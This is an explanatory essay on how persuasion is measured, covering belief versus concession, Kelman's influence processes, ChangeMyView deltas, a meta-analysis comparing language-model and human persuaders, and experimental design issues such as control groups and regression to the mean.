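# Measuring whether persuasion is durable: belief change, concession and the validity of persuasion experiments

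## What counts as persuading someone?

Persuasion is the deliberate attempt to change what other people believe, favour or do by communicating with them. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists studied it with speeches, leaflets and recorded messages. In the 2020s, researchers began to study persuasion by large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Typically, a participant reads a message from the model or discusses an issue with it, and is then asked for their opinion. Many researchers conclude that the model changed people's minds, but how well their evidence supports that conclusion depends on what they measured.

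Suppose a voter rates her support for rent control at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. She argues about it with a chatbot for ten minutes, types "good point" along the way, and then rates her support at 44. A month later she rates it at 37. At the next election she votes against a rent control measure, as she did the last time. Four researchers could each honestly say they had measured persuasion in this case and still report different results. One who kept only the transcript would count her as persuaded. One who stopped after the second rating would report a gain of 14 points, one who came back after a month would report a gain of 7, and one who could see her ballot would report no change.

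### Belief, attitude, concession, action

The encyclopedia entry *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines believing something as regarding it as true. The voter may or may not believe that rent control discourages building. Her rating of 30 expresses an attitude, which in survey research means how far a person favours or opposes something. A belief can change without the attitude changing. She may come to believe that rent control keeps elderly tenants in their homes and still oppose it, because she cares more about the supply of new flats.

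A concession is a statement to the persuader or an audience that an argument succeeded or that one's view has changed. "Good point" is a weak concession because it accepts an argument without accepting its conclusion. Users of ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, concede more formally by giving a mark called a delta to a comment they say changed their view. An action is something the person does outside the discussion, such as voting, donating or getting vaccinated.

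Belief is the hardest of these to observe because it is a standing disposition that people display only some of the time. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, the philosopher Alston lists what we expect of someone who believes a claim. She tends to say it is true when asked, to feel that it is true when she considers it, to believe what she takes to follow from it, and to use it as a premise in her reasoning. She would tend to be surprised to learn that it is false, and she tends to act as would be appropriate if it were true, given her goals and other beliefs. Other states of mind can block any of these tendencies. Alston notes that a person can feel very certain of something and often fail to act on it. A survey question measures the first tendency, and a researcher who wants to know about the others has to measure them separately.

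### Public agreement and private change

The classic evidence that people say things they do not privately accept comes from Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. Asch (1952) reported results for fifty male college students, each placed in a group of people who posed as fellow participants but were following Asch's instructions. Group members took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched a given line in length. In 12 of 18 rounds, the others all gave the same plainly wrong answer before the student's turn. The students answered wrongly in about a third of these rounds, while students who judged the lines without that pressure made almost no mistakes. In a later variation, students wrote down their answers while the others still spoke, and they went along with the group less often.

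That fall suggests that the majority had not simply convinced the students, who would then have written what they had been ready to say. But Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016), a teaching summary of Asch's 1955 article, describes some students who decided that they were wrong and the group was right, and others who did not want to spoil the researchers' results. The second motive should worry anyone who runs a persuasion experiment. Asch could also recognise a false report because he knew what a student with normal eyesight would see. Researchers on political persuasion have no comparable check on a participant's rating of rent control.

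The social psychologist Herbert Kelman found that judging persuasion by public agreement can favor the treatment that changes private attitudes less. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953), he gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their own opinion, then asked them to write essays with their views. He pressed one group hard to support the message and promised an attractive reward for doing so, while he left another group much freer. The first group's essays agreed with the message more. But questionnaires before and after showed that attitudes changed more in the freer group, even among pupils whose essays had not conformed.

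Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, divided social influence into three processes. Under compliance, a person goes along to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and expresses the opinion only when the influencer can observe it. Under identification, she adopts the opinion because it sustains a relationship that is part of how she sees herself, as a patient may adopt a doctor's outlook. She believes it, but her belief depends on the relationship, and she expresses it when the relationship is on her mind. Under internalisation, she adopts the opinion because it fits her own values, and she may express it whenever those values are relevant, with or without the persuader.

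Kelman tested the scheme on Black college freshmen, who heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The recordings presented the speaker as controlling rewards and punishments, as attractive to be associated with, as credible, or as none of these. Every student then filled in three attitude questionnaires, the first with the speaker in mind and able to see the answers, the second with the speaker in mind but unable to see them, and the third with neither condition in place. Kelman (2006) reports in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that the attitude change produced by the powerful speaker depended on the speaker seeing the answers, the change produced by the attractive speaker depended on students having the speaker in mind, and the change produced by the credible speaker depended on neither.

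So the same person can give different answers to the same question, and the differences are informative. A rating that a participant enters a minute after a chat, knowing that researchers will read it, resembles Kelman's first questionnaire more than his third. The resemblance is loose, because the research team is watching rather than the chatbot. A later survey that never mentions the conversation is closer to the third. A person can internalise a belief even when the argument for it is bad. In *Processes of Opinion Change*, Kelman (1961) gives an example of internalisation in which an authoritarian person adopts racist attitudes because they fit a paranoid view of the world. He adds that the three processes seldom occur in pure form.

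### Believing a claim and accepting it

A person can sincerely concede a claim without believing it, because accepting a claim is different from believing it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew this distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). In his account, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel it true when one attends to it. Such feelings come in degrees and can't be summoned at will. To accept a claim is to choose a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, "whether or not one feels it to be true". Alston gives the example of a defensive captain in American football who lines up his players on the premise that the other side will run through the middle. He is far from sure that they will, but he has to choose a formation.

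People in an argument often accept a premise without believing it. The voter may tell the chatbot "fine, say it does keep people housed" to see what follows, then drop the premise when she closes the window. She is not lying, and she is not complying in Kelman's sense, because she is not seeking approval. Cohen asks whether we should presume that assertions express what speakers believe or what they accept. A transcript alone will often not show which.

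Cohen and Alston disagree about what belief includes, and so about how well actions show what someone believes. Cohen defines belief as the disposition to feel that something is so, and uses "acceptance" for taking a claim as a premise in reasoning. On his account, someone who acts on a claim has shown that she accepts it, but she may not believe it. Alston considers reasoning and acting from a claim part of what it is to believe it, which makes action better evidence of belief, though he grants that people can act as if they believed something they do not. Survey researchers rarely need to take a side, but they need to know that neither philosopher treats behaviour as proof of belief.

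### What a randomised experiment adds

A change in whatever the researcher measures may have nothing to do with the chatbot. The voter might have read about an eviction that evening, or answered carelessly the first time. To separate the chatbot's effect from these other causes, a computer randomly assigns each participant to either the persuasive conversation or a control conversation on an unrelated topic. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Both groups are also exposed to the same news. If ratings rise by an average of 12 points after the persuasive conversation and 3 after the control conversation, the estimated treatment effect is 9 points, with some uncertainty because the groups may still differ by chance.

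That 9 is a group-level result. We cannot observe how our voter would have answered if she had spent the ten minutes chatting about dogs, so we cannot know how many of her 14 points the argument produced.

Methodologists distinguish three kinds of validity. Internal validity is whether the difference between the groups came from the treatment. Random assignment provides it at the start, but researchers can lose it if, say, irritated people abandon the persuasive conversation while nobody abandons the chat about dogs. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. If the 44 records politeness, it is a poor measure of attitude however carefully the researchers randomised. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, settings and times. Participants who must finish a conversation to be paid may respond differently from people who can walk away.

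### Seven studies, six outcomes

Researchers on language models have used the word "persuasion" for quite different things. The clearest illustration is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, from December 2025. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, asked whether models persuade people better than humans do. They searched five databases up to May 2025 and screened 112 distinct records. To qualify, a study had to compare model and human persuaders directly, keep the observations in the two conditions independent, and report enough statistics to calculate an effect. Seven studies with 17,422 participants qualified and yielded twelve estimates. Sorted by outcome, the twelve look like this:

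| Outcome | Estimates | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | 4 | Political conversations with GPT-4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Policy support | 3 | Single messages on politics or health from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
| Perceived message effectiveness | 2 | Single pro-vaccination messages from GPT-3 |
| Agreement with a claim | 1 | Single propaganda texts from GPT-3 |
| Intention to act | 1 | Single health stories from GPT-4 |
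| Compliance rate | 1 | Quiz conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.5 |

"Compliance" in the last row means doing what the persuader urged, whatever the motive, so it is broader than Kelman's term. Perceived message effectiveness is a reader's judgement of how convincing a message is. Hölbling and colleagues classify it under "attitude", although a reader can find a message convincing without changing her own mind. Aware of this problem, they took from each study the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour and used judgements of effectiveness only where a study offered nothing better. This rule is sensible, but studies that measured only perceived effectiveness still can't show whether anyone's beliefs or behaviour changed.

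The team put the twelve results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means that the model did better than the human. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to just under 0.1. On a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25, a *g* of 0.02 is half a point. The team estimated that 76 per cent of the variation among the twelve estimates (the *I*² statistic) came from real differences between the effects rather than sampling error, so the average of 0.02 is a poor guide to any single effect.

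This is decent evidence against the claim that the models of that period, from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, were generally more persuasive than people. It doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the comparison group in every study met a human persuader. The difference would be zero whether both persuaders moved people by ten points or neither moved them at all. Telling these cases apart requires a control group with no persuader.

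The pooled figure also cannot show whether models do better on one outcome than on another. Dividing by the standard deviation puts a vaccination message's effectiveness score and a quiz-taker's choice in the same unit, but they still measure different things. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of model, the format and the subject area explained the variation between studies. None of these was significant alone. Together they accounted for 82 per cent of the variance between studies, but the analysis fitted five coefficients to twelve estimates, and the team warns of overfitting. The team did not test the type of outcome and could hardly have done so, because all four estimates of attitude change come from back-and-forth political conversations and both estimates of perceived effectiveness come from one-off messages about vaccines. Any apparent advantage of conversation over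 single messages could therefore partly reflect a difference in what the studies measured.

Hölbling and colleagues also did not code the interval between the message and the measurement in each study. They call for longitudinal designs to find out whether effects persist. Every study drew its participants from online panels, mostly American, and they call for participants from elsewhere too.

### Five outcomes in order of what they demand

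One can arrange the outcomes by how much each asks of the person:

1. A concession costs a few typed words, and the persuader is there to read them.
2. An immediate change in rating asks her to give a different answer from the one she gave a few minutes ago, usually to researchers rather than to the persuader.
3. A lasting change has to survive weeks of ordinary life, in which she forgets the arguments and hears the other side.
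4. A change in related beliefs requires her to carry the new view over to questions that the conversation never touched. Kelman found a trace of this in a 1960 experiment with a recorded talk on science teaching. When the talk tied the proposal to the value of personal responsibility, the new attitudes spread to other issues more readily than when it tied the proposal to groups the listeners admired.
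5. An action costs time, money or a vote.

A person can reach one of these levels without passing through the ones below it. Kelman's pupils changed their attitudes after writing essays that conceded nothing. People can also act without changing their views. They may sign a petition to get rid of the canvasser, follow a chatbot's advice in a quiz because a prize depends on it and they have no better idea, or get vaccinated because their employer insists. Attitudes can also change without affecting a vote, which has only two sides and so doesn't register small shifts. Our voter's rating of rent control rose from 30 to 37, but she opposes it at either score, so she would vote the same way whether or not her attitude had really changed.

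## Does conceding an argument show a changed mind?

Concessions are the easiest of these outcomes to collect, because people write them down during arguments without a researcher asking. The forum ChangeMyView, which opened in January 2013, holds tens of thousands. A user posts an opinion and explains the reasoning in at least 500 characters, and other users argue against it. The poster has to start replying within three hours, according to the encyclopedia article *r/changemyview*. If a comment changes her view, even partly, she replies with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed and why. A program, DeltaBot, confirms the delta and keeps a public leaderboard of the users who have earned the most. Other readers can give deltas too, since the forum's instructions ask "any user" whose view a comment changed to do so (quoted in The Next Web, 2019).

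WVTF's radio report *Change My View on Reddit Helps People Challenge Their Own Opinions* (2017) describes how one poster, Liz Weeks, came to give a delta. She had posted a view about cash and gifts that rested on what is best for the recipient. Most challengers attacked that premise, and 35 pages of argument did not persuade her. Then someone accepted the premise but pointed out that cash isn't always best for the recipient, since people don't always know what to buy for themselves. Weeks called this "a very good point" and gave a delta. The forum recorded this as a success, though she still held the premise that most challengers had attacked.

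### How the delta became a research measure

In 2015 a moderator of the forum wrote to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had been blogging about the lack of research on debating tactics. The moderator offered a record of thousands of debates, with the successful comments already marked. Caplan published the letter in *Change My View* (2015).

The first large study, *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), came a year later. It covered 20,626 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, containing about 1.26 million posts and replies, and counted only deltas from original posters. About 70 per cent of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster ended without a delta. Where ten or more people took part, each of the first two challengers was about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with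 the poster were more likely to win a delta, but none of the 129 who wrote six or more replies in such an exchange did.

To study wording, the team wanted pairs of replies that differed in little except success. They matched each challenger who won a delta with one in the same discussion who did not, choosing the person whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Both members of a pair were therefore addressing the same poster about the same opinion, usually with similar claims. The team used 3,456 pairs to build a statistical model that predicted which member of each pair had won, and tested it on 807 later pairs.

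Word counts of the opening replies were enough to identify the winner in about 60 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, because winning replies tended to be longer. A model that used only the overlap in wording between each reply and the original post was right 65 per cent of the time, and almost as often when the team cut both replies to the same length. Winning replies used more content words that the poster had not used, included more links and were calmer in tone.

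Tan and colleagues did not claim that any of these features caused the success. Each of their pairs has the same poster and roughly the same subject, but the two challengers are different people, and one who includes a link may simply know the subject. Later work agrees with them only in part. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compared users at the top of the all-time leaderboard with equally active users. As the earlier study would suggest, the top persuaders wrote longer comments and cited more evidence, but their comments were also more likely to overlap in meaning with the poster's. They also used less informal language, whereas Dayter and Messerli, in *Persuasive language and features of formality on the R/CHANGEMYVIEW subreddit*, found no systematic difference in formality between comments with and without deltas. Some of this disagreement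 may arise because one study compared people and the others compared comments.

Researchers have continued to use deltas to measure persuasion. A decade later, *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, used the same collection of discussions and treated a delta as evidence that a comment had changed the poster's view. The University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum also relied on deltas.

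### What a delta can mean

Suppose the voter from the rent control example posts her opposition on ChangeMyView. She might end up supporting rent control, or she might narrow her claim and oppose it except for elderly tenants. She might also grant that it keeps some people in their homes but oppose it as much as before. Any of these could earn a challenger a delta. The forum's rule clearly covers the first two, since partial changes count. It covers the third only if she had previously denied that rent control keeps some people in their homes.

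She may also give a delta for reasons that have little to do with rent control. Someone has written her six careful paragraphs, and a delta is a polite way to thank them. She can also use it to end an exchange she is tired of, or to show other users that she came in good faith, on a forum where posters commit to being open to change. Deltas appear beside the recipient's user name as an honour, and the giver loses nothing, so a delta is partly a gift. In Kelman's terms, some deltas would be compliance. The required explanation probably deters the emptiest ones, but a poster can still sincerely explain why a point is good and keep her conclusion.

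Nobody knows how common each kind is. No published survey appears to have asked people who gave deltas how far their views moved. Sugar describes interviews with 15 forum members, but they were about the forum's design and social norms. *Change My View?* (2026) has the closest thing to a coding scheme for the size of the change. It separates full reversals, modifications of a position, and concessions in which the poster acknowledges good points without fully changing her mind. Sorting a large sample of deltas this way would be useful, though coders would still have only what posters chose to write.

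Without such data, researchers have had to choose an interpretation, and they have chosen different ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asks language models to predict deltas and tells them that a delta requires "a total shift or a substantial adjustment" of the original stance. *LiFT* (2026) uses much looser labelling instructions, which count concessions and acknowledgments as evidence that the view changed. Weeks's exchange would clearly be a success under the looser instructions, but whether it counted as one under the stricter ones would depend on how much of her view about cash remained.

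The forum's founder, Kal Turnbull, later offered a way to separate some of these cases. On the stand-alone site he launched in 2019, users could give a delta for a changed mind or mark a comment as illuminating (Engadget, 2019). Someone who had learned something but kept her view could use the second mark instead of a delta.

### What a delta misses

Deltas are rare. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) examined nine years of social and political discussions on the forum and found that posters gave deltas to 38,165 of 3,690,687 comments, about 1 per cent. We can learn little from most of the rest, because the poster may never have read them. A better comparison group is the 504,550 comments that posters answered without giving a delta. Counting both groups, posters gave deltas to about 7 per cent of the comments they are known to have read.

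The study treats an answer without a delta as further evidence that the comment did not change the poster's view. That is reasonable on average, but people don't announce every change. Posters may dislike admitting in public that a stranger was right, or may only notice a week later that an argument has persuaded them. They may also think a shift from strong to mild opposition isn't worth reporting. Although the delta can overstate some shifts, *Change My View?* concludes that it "almost certainly understates" small ones.

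A delta can also credit the wrong comment. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) describes posters who read a comment without awarding it a delta, argue with other people, and then return to award it one. Something they read in between may have changed how they saw the comment. The study therefore reconstructed the order in which each poster probably read the discussion and credited the last comment read before the delta. This is sensible, but it relies on a guess about reading order, and it credits only one comment when several may have contributed to the change.

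A discussion has one original poster and possibly thousands of silent readers, some of whom may change their minds. Readers can give deltas too, but those who never comment leave no trace, and Tan and colleagues left out the deltas that other users gave. A comment might persuade many readers but not a stubborn poster, or persuade the poster but few readers.

A delta on ChangeMyView records that a poster reported a changed view, but not whether the change lasted. The closest evidence comes from *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022), which checked whether users who reported a changed view then joined or left political communities elsewhere on the site. They did so for a handful of communities. For example, users were roughly 20 per cent more likely to abandon r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, after reporting a change of opinion.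 So at least some deltas are more than a courtesy. But the study is observational, and someone already drifting away from a political group might both post her doubts on ChangeMyView and leave the group, without any comment having caused either.

Finally, posters have volunteered to be challenged. The forum asks for people who "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view", and some will have been wavering before anyone replied. Arguments therefore probably succeed more often there than they would with people who had not asked for one, and Tan and colleagues warn that persuasion may work differently where people are less open-minded. Even among these volunteers, most gave no delta, so the forum provides little evidence that arguing on the internet usually works.

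### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people each post an opinion, and 100 of them each give one delta. The next day, perfectly accurate private interviews show what each of the 1,000 now believes. The numbers are invented, since nobody has run this study.

| After the discussion | Gave a delta | Gave no delta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed their view | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Narrowed their claim | 38 | 67 | 105 |
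| Kept the view they posted | 50 | 825 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 100 deltas mark a reversal. If we also count narrowed claims as real changes, 50 per cent of the deltas reflect a real change. Of the 125 people who changed their views, 50 gave a delta, or 40 per cent. Researchers who test search engines call the first share precision and the second recall. Both depend on what we count as a change. If we count only reversals, precision falls to 12 per cent, but recall rises to 60 per cent because 12 of the 20 people who reversed gave a delta.

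Counting deltas puts the rate of change at 10 per cent, when the true rate is 12.5 per cent. The two figures are close only because the 50 people who conceded without changing their minds largely offset the 75 who changed their minds without conceding. If a researcher studied the 100 winning comments to learn what persuades people, half of those comments would not have persuaded the person who conceded.

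Comparing persuaders is even riskier. Suppose a second persuader argues with a similar thousand people and changes as many minds as the first, but flatters them, so that 30 more of those who kept their view give a delta out of courtesy. The second persuader then collects 130 deltas to the first's 100 and looks 30 per cent more persuasive, despite changing no more minds. Randomly assigning posters to the two persuaders would not solve this, because the flattery is part of what the second persuader does. The difference between their totals would be sound if both drew the same number of polite deltas. A researcher who compares deltas is therefore assuming that polite deltas and unreported changes of mind are about equally common for both persuaders.

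### Judging a message convincing

Dayter and Messerli describe an earlier team that preferred karma, the score a comment gets from Reddit users' votes, because it is more plentiful than deltas, which are rare. But votes come largely from people other than the poster and reflect what those people think of the comment. Karma is therefore closer to a measure of perceived persuasiveness, which Hölbling and colleagues called perceived message effectiveness. A person can rate a message as persuasive when she already agreed with it, or when she expects it to work on somebody else. A concession is at least a statement by the person being persuaded about her own view.

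OpenAI made this substitution in a test built from ChangeMyView posts, described in its *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on one of its models. The company collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same kind of post. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or a model reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 evaluations, OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models scored between about 80 and 90. OpenAI reserved the description "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95. Its *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, reports the same range for a newer model.

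OpenAI wrote that the test "aims to directly measure persuasiveness", but the test used the forum's posts without the posters' verdicts. Bystanders judged the replies, and nobody checked whether a reply changed anyone's view. Like the results that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, the percentile only compares models with people, so a model could have reached the 90th percentile without changing any poster's mind. The result is good evidence that people found the models' arguments well made, but not that the models would have earned more deltas, let alone changed more minds.

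OpenAI soon moved on from the test. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, lists only two persuasion tests, both games in which the model tries to persuade another language model, whose concessions raise separate problems. The company wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion involves more than persuasive writing and depends on how content is personalised, spread and presented over time. In April, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of its framework for severe risks and left it to other measures, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. OpenAI's reasons in February concerned reach and repetition, and did not address the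 more basic doubt about whether ratings track changed minds.

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe had already given grounds for that doubt. In a 2018 review of 151 comparisons between two messages, he found that the message people judged more persuasive was also the more effective one in 58 per cent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. His figure doesn't transfer directly to OpenAI's test, which compared large pools of replies instead of two messages at a time. A large gap in ratings may also be more informative than a small one. But given his finding, anyone who treats ratings as a stand-in for effects needs to show that the ratings predict them.

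Some evidence seems to point the other way. In a 2007 meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail pooled 40 results. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message's effectiveness and their attitudes. They concluded that these ratings are useful for developing campaigns. O'Keefe objects that this correlation is across people, while a campaign designer needs to compare messages.

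An invented example shows how ratings can correlate with attitude change across readers even when the higher-rated message persuades less. Three people read message A and rate it 5, 4 and 3, and their attitudes move by 8, 5 and 2 points. Three others read message B and rate it 4, 3 and 2, and their attitudes move by 9, 6 and 3 points. Across the six readers, higher ratings go with larger shifts, with a correlation of about 0.73. Yet message A has the higher average rating, 4 against 3, and the smaller average effect, 5 points against 6. So Dillard's correlation and O'Keefe's 58 per cent can both be right, and O'Keefe's figure is the relevant one for deciding which of two messages, or which of two models, persuades more.

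Asking people for their own attitudes seems to work much better than asking what they think of the argument. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe drew on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This suggests that researchers who can't observe behaviour should measure attitudes instead, though it doesn't mean that a ten-point change in attitude produces a matching change in behaviour.

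## How is a change in stated opinion measured?

The most common method in published research on persuasion by language models is to ask participants to rate their own attitude before and after a conversation, according to *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026). Ratings have an advantage over deltas because they come from every participant, including those who concede nothing. But researchers still have to subtract any change that would have happened without the persuader.

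### The experiment step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for rent control. They recruit 1,000 people who oppose it and ask each to rate their support from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns 500 to argue about rent control with the chatbot and 500 to a control conversation about whether dogs are better than cats. Afterwards, everyone rates their support again. The researchers analyze all participants in their assigned groups, even those who barely argued. If they removed the bored participants, the treated group would contain only the more engaged ones.

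Say the treated group rises from an average of 30 to 44, as the voter in the earlier example did, while the control group rises from 30 to 32. The estimated treatment effect is therefore 12 points, not 14. The simplest formula for it is the difference in means:

effect = *Ȳ*₁ − *Ȳ*₀ = 44 − 32 = 12

Here *Ȳ*₁ is the average second rating in the treated group and *Ȳ*₀ is the average second rating in the control group. The formula ignores the first ratings, although chance may have left one group slightly more favourable at the start. Researchers usually adjust for this with a regression:

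*Yᵢ* = *a* + *τTᵢ* + *bXᵢ* + *eᵢ*

The subscript *i* stands for one participant. *Yᵢ* is her second rating and *Xᵢ* her first. *Tᵢ* is 1 if the computer assigned her to the persuasive conversation and 0 if it assigned her to the control. The number *τ* (tau) is the treatment effect, and *b* is how much higher the second rating tends to be for each extra point on the first. The constant *a* is the expected second rating of a control participant who started at 0, and *eᵢ* is whatever the rest of the equation fails to predict about this person. Software chooses the *a*, *τ* and *b* that make the sum of the squared *eᵢ* as small as possible. The resulting estimate is the difference in means minus a correction for the unequal start:

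estimated *τ* = (*Ȳ*₁ − *Ȳ*₀) − *b*(*X̄*₁ − *X̄*₀)

where *X̄*₁ and *X̄*₀ are the two groups' average first ratings.

Suppose the treated group happened to start at 31 and the control group at 29, that *b* is 0.8, and that the groups finished at 44.8 and 31.2. The difference in final means is 13.6, which is too high because it includes part of the treated group's head start. Comparing the gains, 13.8 and 2.2, gives 11.6, which is slightly too low because it subtracts the whole head start, when only 80% of it would be expected to last. The regression subtracts only that 80%, giving 13.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 12.

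All three methods would give the same answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but the regression is more precise than the other two. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 within each group, the difference in means from 1,000 people has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.1 points. If first and second ratings also correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating reduces that margin to about 1.9 points.

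### Regression to the mean

One likely reason people warm to rent control after ten minutes on dogs and cats is the way the researchers recruited them. The researchers wanted opponents, so they chose people who rated rent control low. Some were firm opponents, but others had just read about a bad tenant or misread the question. The accidents that lowered their first rating are unlikely to recur, so the group's average drifts back towards the population's, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

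The drift can be large. Imagine a study of people who strongly believe some claim. The researchers recruit people whose first ratings average 85, from a population that averages 50. The test-retest correlation, which is how closely two ratings by the same people agree when nobody tries to persuade them, is 0.8. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions and the relation between them is a straight line, then:

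expected second rating = 50 + 0.8 × (85 − 50) = 78

The group will drop by 7 points without any persuasion. A researcher who had a chatbot argue against the claim but ran no control group could attribute those 7 points to the chatbot. The same arithmetic would explain the 2-point change in the rent control example if the population average there were 40, since 40 + 0.8 × (30 − 40) = 32.

Random assignment solves the problem because both groups drift equally, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the drift. Researchers can also recruit people using one rating and take a second rating as the baseline. In the example, the second ratings would average about 78, and later ratings would stay near that average as long as the chance influences on each rating are unrelated.

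### Choosing the control

The size of a treatment effect depends on what the control group did. Suppose the researchers ran several control groups at once, all starting at 30, and the persuasive conversation again brought people to 44:

| Control group | Average second rating | Estimated effect | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 31 | 13 | Whether being sent to this chatbot changes ratings at all |
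| Neutral conversation | 32 | 12 | Whether arguing about rent control does more than chatting |
| Static text arguing for rent control | 40 | 4 | Whether conversation does more than reading |

If the control group has no conversation, the 13 points include any effect of ten minutes with a friendly chatbot on a person's mood or patience. A neutral conversation is a good default control because it removes most of that effect. However, the measured difference still combines the effect of the persuader's arguments with the effect of thinking about rent control for ten minutes. Someone who has to defend her opinion may notice its weak points without help. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a group whose chatbot asks about rent control but takes no side.

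The 4 points in the last row are the small amount that conversation added to the effect of the text, but they are easy to misread as weak persuasion. The text moved people 8 points more than the neutral conversation did, so both the chatbot and the text were persuasive. Comparisons between a model and a human persuader, like those that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, can be misread in the same way.

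Whichever control they use, researchers estimate the effect of being assigned to a chatbot with certain instructions. Wardle and colleagues stress that, unlike with a leaflet or a video, no two participants get the same conversation. They draw on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A treatment effect averages these people with those who found the chatbot authoritative. Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised trials are essential for showing cause, but want researchers to study the conversations as well.

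### Ceilings, averages and midpoints

On a scale from 0 to 100, a participant who starts at 95 can show at most 5 points of movement in favour, however good the argument. This ceiling effect shrinks the average change when many participants already agree with the persuader, and the floor at 0 does the same for arguments against. If one chatbot argues for a policy that participants initially rate at 90 and another argues for a policy they rate at 40, the second may look more persuasive only because its participants had more room to move.

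Even away from the ends of the scale, the same average change can result from very different individual changes. Suppose one persuader moves each of 100 people from 30 to 42, while another moves 20 people from 30 to 90 and leaves 80 at 30. Both raise the average by 12 points, but only the second moves anyone across the midpoint of 50, turning a fifth of the group into supporters.

The share of people who cross the midpoint can make small changes look large. If a persuader moves 100 people from 48 to 52, this measure counts all of them as converted, though each moved only 4 points. It also requires a control group, because people near 50 cross the midpoint by chance in both directions. The share is more useful when people face a yes-or-no choice, such as a ballot measure, while the average is better for detecting small changes. Researchers who publish the full distribution of ratings let readers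 see both.

### Does asking beforehand change the effect?

The first rating makes the estimate more precise, but it might also affect the second. A participant who has just written down 30 might stay near it to seem consistent. The first question might also start her thinking about rent control before anyone has argued with her, or help her guess what the study is testing. For these reasons, many political scientists have asked for opinions only after the treatment.

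Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies comparing the designs to test whether that caution was warranted. The designs with repeated ratings tended to give the same results as the usual one, with much better precision. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, a researcher who asks only afterwards needs about 1,000 people, while one who also asks beforehand needs between 200 and 600, depending on how strongly the two ratings correlate.

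In a larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) reran six published experiments with 13,163 American adults and randomly varied whether each experiment used repeated ratings. In one experiment, they told some participants that foreign aid takes up about 1 per cent of the federal budget, then measured support for spending on it. Treatment effects were slightly but consistently smaller with repeated ratings. Jordan and colleagues still recommend the design for most purposes because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. They found it suitable even when the two ratings came close together in a short survey.

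The two teams' results probably differ because the second team had a large enough sample to detect a small bias. If the finding also applies to chatbots, experiments that ask for participants' opinions beforehand will slightly understate persuasion. It may not apply, because someone who has just spent ten minutes arguing with a chatbot about rent control can guess the study's purpose more easily than someone who has read one sentence about the federal budget. That guess could bias her answer in the opposite direction, which would need to be tested separately.

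Jordan and colleagues also tested a within-subject design, in which each person receives both the treatment and the control and gives a rating after each. This design suits small changes in question wording, but it has a serious flaw for measuring persuasion, because people who meet the persuader first may still feel the effect when they give their control rating. Suppose the true effect is 12 points and half of it remains by the second round. In the first round, people who met the persuader are 12 points ahead of those who had the control conversation, which is accurate. In the second round, people who have just met the persuader are only 6 points ahead of those who met the persuader earlier. Averaging the two rounds gives 9 points, and the underestimate grows as more of the effect persists.

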